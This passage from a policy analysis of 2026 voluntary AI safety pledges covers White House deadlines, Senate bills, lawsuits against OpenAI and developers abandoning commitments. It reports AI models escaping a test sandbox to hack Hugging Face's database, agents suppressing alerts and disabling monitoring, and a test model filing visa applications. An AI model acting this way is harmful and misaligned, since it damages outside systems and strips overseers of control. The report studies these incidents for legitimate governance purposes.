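Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon both attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Their reasons are unclear. A general dislike of such pledges is unlikely, because both companies had signed the 2023 commitments in the first group and the EU's code in full. They may have wanted more time with the newly circulated draft, but the six signatories had no more time than they did. Bezos founded Amazon but is not its chief executive, so he may not have been the right person to commit the company, though that would not explain why Microsoft did not sign.

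Their absence weakens the claim that the industry is united more than it limits testing of the strongest models, most of which come from companies that did sign. Huang said that developers were "moving together as one", but two of the six companies that scored highest on the 2023 commitments had not signed the 2026 pledge.

### The deadlines agreed in December

For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December 2026 the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to five dates, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, which uses the name SpaceX for the company behind xAI. The last column below describes how an outsider could tell whether a company had met each date.

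| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company discloses; most developers could point to an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either side publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
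| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only what the company discloses |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | Little, and "aim to" excuses a company that does not manage it |

The dates are an improvement, because a company with no auditor on 1 January will have missed a specific deadline. The carmakers' pledge of 1998 eventually led to a law partly because everyone could see that the industry had missed its target. Missed deadlines under the accord would be harder for outsiders to see, since only the roadmap has to be public.

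They are also easy to meet. The companies gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor but set no date for the auditor to finish. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit deep enough to catch cherry-picked test results takes months, so at the end of December a signatory will probably have a contract and no findings. The deadline for hiring an auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the internal standards that the auditor might check. The commitment does not specify how much access the auditor gets, who else pays for its work or whether anyone outside the company reads the report.

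The extra cost is small for most of the signatories. Illinois's mandatory audits begin in January 2028, so hiring an auditor in December 2026 mainly brings that expense forward by a year. This makes the audit promise more believable, because the companies have little to gain by breaking it. It also suggests that the Illinois law, more than the accord, will determine whether outside audits last.

### The Super Intelligence Force

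The task force that agreed the deadlines, the Super Intelligence Force, did not exist when the companies signed. Trump announced it on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks among its members. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of the vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that Trump had left off his list five days before the announcement.

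*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first official meeting on 15 October. The members adopted a charter that gave them 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. They commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord, so the 2026 pledge, unlike the 2023 one, has official monitors. A White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

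The force has been firmest about incidents. That week its leaders warned AI companies that late notification, inadequate fixes and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and another vice chair, is to build a reporting system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

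This demand covers more events than state law does. California would probably not require a developer to report a test model that files visa applications, because that injures nobody. Nor would it usually require a report of a jailbreak that a company finds and fixes within a day. But California's developers know which events they must report, by when, and what the maximum fine is. The force has published no equivalent. Developers still have some reason to take its warning seriously, because in June the administration took Anthropic's best models offline within hours. They may therefore report more than any statute would require.

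### Whether the accord displaced Warner's bill

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory review of frontier models. It would create an AI Safety Board and require safety testing before developers release new models. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill failed. The signing of a voluntary pledge and the failure of a binding bill on the same day look like a clear case of self-regulation pre-empting legislation.

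The first reason to doubt this is that Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any one of the 100 senators objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The accord could therefore have killed the bill only if no senator would have objected without it. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee and was negotiating a different AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, so he had reason to block Warner's bill regardless of what happened at the lunch. Warner, who had made AI a central issue of his re-election campaign, may have expected an objection and wanted it on record before the November election.

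Warner did not choose the date in response to the accord either. Belmore (2026) reported on 24 September, in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, that he planned to make the request that day. He had been working on the subject since at least July, when he introduced another bill, the Secure AI Development Act. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes the bill as combining mandatory government testing before deployment with a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

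The bill Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing is a better test because it had a more realistic chance of passing. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called it the most likely route to action that year. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. If the accord had displaced this bill, the loss would have been considerable.

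But the talks were in trouble before anyone had thought of the accord. Gold reported on 11 September that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go. Four days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the same resistance in Washington. Zuckerberg and Johnson had their conversation the following week. Early on 29 September, hours before the lunch, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said it frustrated him.

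Supporters of regulation were also divided over the override of state laws. On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate from a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, and warned that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It also asked Congress to leave the states free to go further. The negotiators' draft would have prevented this, so the coalition had reason to oppose it despite wanting a federal law.

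So both bills would almost certainly have failed in September without the accord. Lyon's account of laws that are already politically out of reach fits better here than the idea that companies sign to head off a threatened law, and fear of Congress can hardly explain why these companies signed. Signing did them little harm, and after a summer of break-ins, refusing in front of the president and the press might have done them a good deal more.

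#### What it could still displace

The accord could have a larger effect on later bills. Suppose, for illustration, that without it Congress had a 5% chance of passing a binding frontier law by the end of 2026 and a 40% chance by the end of 2028. The accord could then lower the first chance by at most 5 percentage points and the second by up to 40.

Johnson's role in the accord is the best reason to expect it to displace some legislation. As Speaker, he has great influence over which bills the House votes on, and his conversation with Zuckerberg produced this alternative to a bill. On the day of the signing, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he pledged "steady hands" but no legislation. He gave reporters other reasons for not legislating, saying that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that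 consensus was elusive. Both were true before the accord, and a Speaker who wanted no law could have cited them without it.

In the Senate, the accord has not visibly reduced the demand for a law. Warner said two days after the signing that he would keep pushing his bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation the following week, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*. However, the Democrats' positions are less informative because most of them wanted a law anyway. If a Republican who had been willing to negotiate cited the accord as a reason to stop, that would be much stronger evidence of its effect on demand. Cruz had said that his committee could still take up a bill in the session after the election, when the companies' first three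 deadlines would be close. If a signatory reached January without an auditor and someone outside the company found out, Warner could cite that failure in support of his bill.

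## How courts and enforcers use voluntary standards

The White House accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it, but breaking it can still lead to costly lawsuits under laws much older than AI. Customers, investors and state attorneys general can sue over misleading statements. Injured people can sue for negligence, and a court may then compare the company's precautions with its competitors'. A few states also give companies a legal defence for following a recognised standard.

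### When a broken promise counts as deception

To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company said, did or left out something likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. It must also show that the point was material, meaning likely to affect the customers' choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. State consumer-protection laws differ in detail, but many set similar tests.

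Suppose a developer tells business customers that it runs every hacking test on a sealed network with staff watching around the clock. An investigator can check this against the network's settings and the staff rota. If nobody was on duty at night, the statement was false. If the developer had written that it "takes security extremely seriously", the investigator would have nothing to check. Courts call such statements puffery and assume that sensible customers discount them. Phrases such as "where appropriate" also help a company, as they do under SB 53. A statement about future plans is hard to challenge too, because it was false only if the company didn't mean it when it made the statement.

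OpenAI has already defended itself by pointing to unclear wording in its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. The safeguards were supposed to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company also called the wording "ambiguous".

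Ambiguity is a better defence against a charge of breaching a framework, as under SB 53, than against a charge of deception. The FTC holds a seller responsible for a false meaning that reasonable customers take from an ambiguous statement, even if another reading is true.

Investors who sue for securities fraud must prove that a false or misleading statement of material fact was made knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it when they traded, and that they lost money as a result. In 2019 a dam belonging to the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits while telling investors that 100% of its dams were certified as stable, a claim that was easy to test because it gave a percentage. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the case.

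The rule is stricter for documents a company files to sell shares to the public. Buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood in these documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic amended such a filing in November 2026, so a specific claim in it about how the company tests its models carries more legal risk than the same claim in a blog post.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

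In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment it believed was isolated. According to City & State Pennsylvania (2026), the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. Lecher (2026) writes in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that there were 700 agents and that no human directed them.

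The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models it was testing, as the AI Security Institute did for its Zero Energy tests. Removing safeguards makes the testing environment much more important, because containment is then the main protection for everyone else.

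### California's case against OpenAI

A coalition of fifteen states asked OpenAI to explain itself, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

Bonta makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with a right the whole community shares. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the risky ones, and impose civil penalties.

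The deception argument rests on OpenAI's public assurances. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly said it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them, but that it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. He also accuses it of breaking its own internal policies. If he can prove this, he can show that the assurances were false, because they were more specific than a general claim to value safety.

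OpenAI could argue that the assurances were not material. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday probably did not choose it because of how the company isolates its research models. A business that lets OpenAI's agents into its computer systems has more reason to care, so the strength of Bonta's claim may depend on which customers he relies on.

The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. California Attorney General Bonta could argue that OpenAI's testing endangered the public even if the company had said nothing about its sandboxes. But a nuisance suit is mainly a way to end a continuing danger, and the Hugging Face attack is over, so Bonta emphasizes other incidents. He says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one attack on the company's own infrastructure, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

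#### Where voluntary standards come into it

In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, Bonta uses OpenAI's public assurances and internal policies against it, but he does not name the Preparedness Framework or SB 53, or refer to other developers' practices. SB 53 is also not one of the two legal grounds on the first page. The statute could still matter, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

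California's attorney general led with the Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer law, even though the state had a new statute, SB 53, built from the developers' own frameworks. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the whole case. The break-in injured nobody, so it probably fell outside the statute's main reporting duties, and OpenAI had already disputed what its framework required. SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many misleading statements separately.

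In October 2025, Bonta had already allowed OpenAI to restructure after winning concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agreement as binding and says it requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A regulator whose permission a company needs can make a promise enforceable without a new law by asking for it in return for that permission.

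#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. In August, the company had promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning.

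Bonta disputes how open the company has been, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents".

Pusateri's point about other labs is fair, since Anthropic's models have also acted on outside systems without permission. It might persuade a judge that an order against one company would not solve the problem. But it does not rebut a deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's own statements were true.

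The case is at an early stage, with no reported ruling on either claim. In a 22 November newsletter, Bonta repeated his allegation that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the break-in. The suit is mainly about harm to ChatGPT users. It makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The case went to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

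On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists his other requests, including a ban on use by minors. Uthmeier cited the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents, such as an attack on the coding service RubyGems.

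He also cited OpenAI's public calls for restraint, writing of the defendants, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This unfairly treats the company's support for regulation as consent to an order. A developer can sincerely want a rule that slows every developer and still object to one that slows only its own work.

An order like this would go further than any of the three state frontier laws, none of which can stop a company from developing a model. The judge would also have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail. No Florida statute defines this, so the judge might well turn to a voluntary standard for outside evaluators. No ruling on the request has been reported.

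### How one company's precautions can bind another

In March 1928 two tugboats, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radio receivers. No law required tugs to carry receivers, and only one tugboat line supplied them to its crews.

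In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable even though their owner could say that it had done what almost everyone in the business did. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Although the case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, courts have since applied its reasoning to negligence in general.

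To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the harm. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc quotes courts that have called industry standards "often highly probative" of that standard, though not conclusive. In one of these cases, from South Carolina, a nine-year-old broke her leg on a school's monkey bars. The trial judge excluded national playground-safety guidelines from evidence because the school district had never adopted them, but the appeal court held that the jury should have heard about them.

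The same reasoning could apply to AI developers. Suppose one developer signs a standard that requires an outside team to attack its testing sandbox before each major run. The checks cost it $2 million a year. A rival refuses to sign and skips the checks. One of the rival's AI agents then escapes and destroys a hospital's records, causing $50 million in damage, and the hospital sues.

If no developer used outside checks, the rival could say that they were untried and that nobody knew what they cost. But because one developer signed, the hospital can call that developer's engineers to explain what the checks involve and what they have caught. Suppose they testify that the checks cut the yearly chance of such an escape from 10% to 2%. The checks would then have prevented an expected loss of 0.08 × $50 million, or $4 million, at a cost of $2 million. Hand later wrote this comparison as a formula,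 under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, so the rival's refusal to sign would not protect it.

If the checks had cost $6 million, the rival would have a good defense for skipping them, even though its competitor paid for them. Early adopters therefore raise the expected standard most for precautions that turn out to be cheap and effective. Evidence of precautions can also help the company that took them. If the signatory's agent had escaped despite the checks, the signatory could use them to show that it had been careful.

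Negligence claims have several limits. The hospital has to prove that an outside check would have found the particular flaw. Many courts also refuse to compensate purely financial losses, which would exclude some of the damage a hacking agent can do. And a court can act only after someone has been harmed, so negligence is a poor tool for preventing a catastrophe.

The law is less settled for AI than Fryc suggests. Fryc writes that courts are already using frameworks such as NIST's to define the standard of care, but the decisions Fryc quotes involve a playground and a cruise line, not an AI developer.

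Following common practice doesn't fully protect a company that knows the practice is inadequate. Fryc notes that it often, but not always, helps defendants avoid punitive damages. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), for example, the manufacturer had followed industry standards but knew about a remaining risk and failed to warn people or fix it. Frontier developers publish long accounts of what their models might do wrong, so they would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the risks.

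#### When a voluntary test becomes a duty

Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a company that voluntarily takes on the protection of other people can be liable for doing it carelessly if those people relied on the company or if its carelessness increased the danger. A developer that takes on safety testing and then rushes it might face such a claim. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns a ChatGPT user whose mental health was deteriorating, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week.

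Florida makes a similar allegation. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes the state's account that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, and that the team responsible later called the process "squeezed". Both sets of plaintiffs can measure OpenAI against its own idea of adequate testing, without showing what the rest of the industry does.

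Plaintiffs still need to connect the missing tests to the harm. For instance, more time spent testing whether GPT-4o helps with biological weapons would not have helped a user in a mental-health crisis.

### What state safe harbours protect

State legislators who want to reward companies for following a voluntary standard have mostly chosen one of two documents. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a free guide to managing a company's AI risks. ISO 42001 is an international standard for a system to manage these risks, and companies can pay an outside body to certify that they meet it. Fryc's survey shows that the effect of citing such standards differs greatly from one law to another. In the table, a deployer is a business that uses an AI system, often one that another company built.

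| State | What the company does | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Follows NIST's framework or another recognised one | A defence to claims under the state's AI Act |
| Colorado, 2024 law as first passed | Deployers run a risk programme in line with NIST, ISO 42001 or similar | Compulsory for deployers; also a defence against the attorney general |
| Montana | Deployers in critical infrastructure adopt a risk framework that considers outside standards | Compulsory, with no defence |
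| California and New York | Large frontier developers disclose how they use outside standards | Disclosure only |
| Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont | Developers test and audit in line with industry best practice and send the attorney general a data sheet | Protection from product-liability claims |

Colorado's example may not last, because a state working group proposed removing the references to outside standards.

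The Texas defence is narrow. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's framework. It applies only to suits under the Texas Act, which the state attorney general enforces and which mostly forbids building AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves. A developer sued by a hospital for negligence could not use the defence, even if it had followed the framework perfectly.

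The wording of a safe harbour determines how much a court can still examine. With a full defence, a company that proves it followed the standard wins even if it caused harm. A bill in Washington state would instead create a presumption that a company following NIST or ISO 42001 had complied with the law, and for deployers the other side could rebut it. Where a standard is only evidence of care, a jury can decide how much weight to give it.

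The bills on product liability could have the largest effect, because they would protect companies from claims by injured people. They would also create a record of red-teaming results and the steps taken to reduce the risks found, since the data sheet must include both. But "industry best practice" is a weak standard if the industry's practice is poor. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a judge can find that a whole industry was careless, and a safe harbour tied to common practice would remove that power.

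NIST's framework and ISO 42001 are also weak guides for frontier developers because they don't specify which hacking tests to run, how to seal a sandbox or what result should stop a release. In principle, OpenAI could have had a management system that was well run on paper in July 2026 and still have lost control of 700 agents.

### Whether lawsuits teach companies to promise less

A company's lawyers could draw the unwelcome lesson from these cases that disclosing less gives enforcers less evidence to use against it. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence. According to Boone, the complaint cites the company's admission in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report from a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise.

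On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The suit may fail for another reason, since private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. But it gives companies reason to be careful about admitting risks as well as making promises.

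Research in finance provides some evidence of this effect. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies a safe harbour for forecasts that came with suitable warnings. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies then published more forecasts. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) looked at 827 class actions over disclosure and found that companies tended to provide less information after investors sued them. Deciding whether to publish an earnings forecast is similar to deciding whether to publish a safety test, because in both cases a company chooses whether to say something that a court may later hold against it.

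The evidence from AI is more limited. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their safety frameworks in later versions, but competition could explain this just as well as fear of lawsuits. The changes also came before California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued. OpenAI kept making promises after the suit, agreeing to the White House deadlines 17 days later.

Promising less would also protect a developer from only part of the risk. It would weaken a deception claim, but Bonta's nuisance claim and the hospital's negligence claim in the example depend on what the company did. Saying nothing can be deceptive if the company knows about a danger that would change its customers' decisions. A developer that wants to sell agents to banks or hospitals also has to tell them something about safety, preferably something more specific than its competitors can offer.

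## What happens when developers refuse or withdraw

A developer can usually avoid following a voluntary standard without openly refusing it. Meta openly refused the EU's AI code, but other developers signed a commitment and then missed its deadline or later rewrote it. In each case, the companies that follow the standard compete with one that does not.

| Developer | Standard | Reason given | Consequence | Change of course |
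|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, now X | EU disinformation code, left in May 2023 | None in public | Still bound by EU law; fined €120 million in 2025 over related duties | No |
| xAI | Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None | Bad press and low ratings | Yes, six months late |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | The same promise | None known | Low grades | No framework by June 2026 |
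| Google | Promises to report on new models, in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Denied breaking any promise | Bad press; a protest letter from British lawmakers | Partly, with a short report after three weeks |
| Meta | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Legal uncertainty; demands beyond the AI Act | Possibly more questions from officials | No |
| xAI | Two of that code's three chapters | Harm to innovation; overreach on copyright | Must prove compliance in other ways | No |
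| DeepSeek and Alibaba | The same code | None known | None visible | No |
| Anthropic | Its own promise to pause, dropped in February 2026 | Rivals might carry on without safeguards | Criticism | Slightly, with softer wording on pauses in April |
| Microsoft and Amazon | White House accord of September 2026 | None known | None visible | Not by early December |

No government punished any of these companies for refusing. X paid a fine, but for breaking a law that applied to it whether or not it had signed anything. The companies that changed course mostly did so by publishing a document, which takes little effort. None reversed a decision when that would have meant delaying a model or giving up a legal position.

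### Twitter and the EU disinformation code

Enough time has passed since Twitter withdrew from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation to see what happened next. Twitter, Google and Facebook were among the code's first signatories in 2018, when signing was purely voluntary. A stricter version followed in June 2022, as the EU was completing the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission wanted the new code to become a recognised way of meeting that requirement.

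Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In February 2023, the Commission complained that Twitter's first report under the new code was short of data and had no information on its work with fact-checkers. Twitter left the code that May. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, wrote "You can run but you can't hide" and pointed out that the DSA's duties would apply to the company from August.

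The Commission opened a formal investigation that December and fined X €120 million two years later. It objected to the misleading design of X's paid blue tick, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and barriers to researchers who wanted data. The code also had commitments on advertising and research access, so leaving it had not freed X from obligations on those subjects. But the fine came two and a half years after X left, and it did not cover disinformation, which the Commission was also investigating.

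In July 2025 the disinformation code became a formal code of conduct under the DSA. According to the Act's preamble, if a platform refuses an invitation to join such a code without a proper explanation, the Commission may take that refusal into account. Independent auditors must now also check every year whether signatories meet their commitments, which makes joining more demanding. Google had already told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not carry out the code's fact-checking commitments in its search engine or on YouTube.

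Twitter's exit did not stop the code from gaining legal weight or lead the other big platforms to leave. Google's retreat is a better guide to how signatories behave when a pledge gains legal force. Like Meta with the EU's AI code, Google became more careful about its commitments once someone was going to check compliance.

### What public criticism has changed

The effect of public criticism is easiest to judge where critics asked for something specific and outsiders can see whether they got it.

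#### xAI's late framework

In February 2025, when its framework was due under the Seoul commitments, xAI published an eight-page draft. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development" and did not explain how xAI would choose or carry out measures against the risks. The company set itself a deadline of 10 May for a final version but missed that too, as the Midas Project pointed out. xAI published a finished framework in August.

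xAI dated its next framework 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect (xAI, 2025). It dated the following version 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission could start fining AI developers, and used terms from the safety chapter of the EU's code (xAI, 2026). Criticism may have hastened the August version, but the legal deadlines explain the later two much better.

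#### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a developer's summary of how it built and tested a model. The company had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. Fortune (2025) found similar promises in a G7 code and the Seoul commitments.

Google published a six-page card on 16 April. The card did not mention outside testing, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

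In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025). Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers. But Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it publicly, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the release decision.

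The criticism probably had some effect, since the addition about outside testers came soon after people noticed the omission. It is less clear that the criticism led to the card itself, because Google had already said that a report was coming. Google could also argue that it had kept its Seoul promise to report on a model's capabilities, since the promise had no deadline. In California, SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report no later than the model's release.

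#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has published grades for AI developers since 2024. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The stated aim is to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The table gives the overall grades from three of the four editions. The earliest grades come from a summary, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

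| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported the December 2025 grades and named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline as having some of the worst. Seven months after this bad publicity, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while DeepSeek and xAI had dropped to an F.

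The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. Meta also answered the institute's survey, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the other four companies did not respond. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the Index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had at first shown little interest in taking part. Tegmark has an interest in saying the Index is influential, but the rise in participation supports his claim.

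The Future of Life Institute's grades are weaker evidence than they look, because a company can raise its score by signing voluntary commitments. Its indicators include whether a company signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the last two editions, so a small change in a grade may come from the change in scoring. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that publish their model weights.

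The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connected a breach of the company's thresholds to a decision about release. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so they did not assess the framework of 30 June. Still, xAI had by then published two final frameworks and was doing worse than before. Public pressure can get a company to publish a framework without getting it to use that framework in its decisions.

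The Index has also failed to stop its four top-ranked companies from weakening their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development when a model approached a danger threshold. The reviewers grade against absolute standards, but a company that mainly cares about outranking its rivals loses little by weakening its commitments when they do the same.

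### How a rival's refusal weakens other companies' promises

Some developers' safety frameworks include clauses that depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI added one to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The clause says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

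Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attempts to get help with a dangerous task, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 80%. OpenAI could relax its own filters to 90% and still meet the last condition. The argument for allowing this is that most people OpenAI turns away can now use the rival's model, so the 99% filters prevent less harm than before but still block as many harmless requests.

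The clause requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so a rival with an identical clause could not use OpenAI's change as a reason to weaken its own further. The clause therefore does not by itself create an endless race to the bottom, but the least careful developer still determines how far everyone else can lower their safeguards. Small adjustments can also add up. If five developers each accept a 5% increase in risk as too small to matter, and each measures it against the level the last one left, total risk ends up 28% higher.

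Critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). It may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. That is a considerable disadvantage if a competitor does without such monitoring, which helps explain why developers want such clauses.

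#### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic went further by promising to pause rather than proceed without adequate safety measures, regardless of what others did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained that promise.

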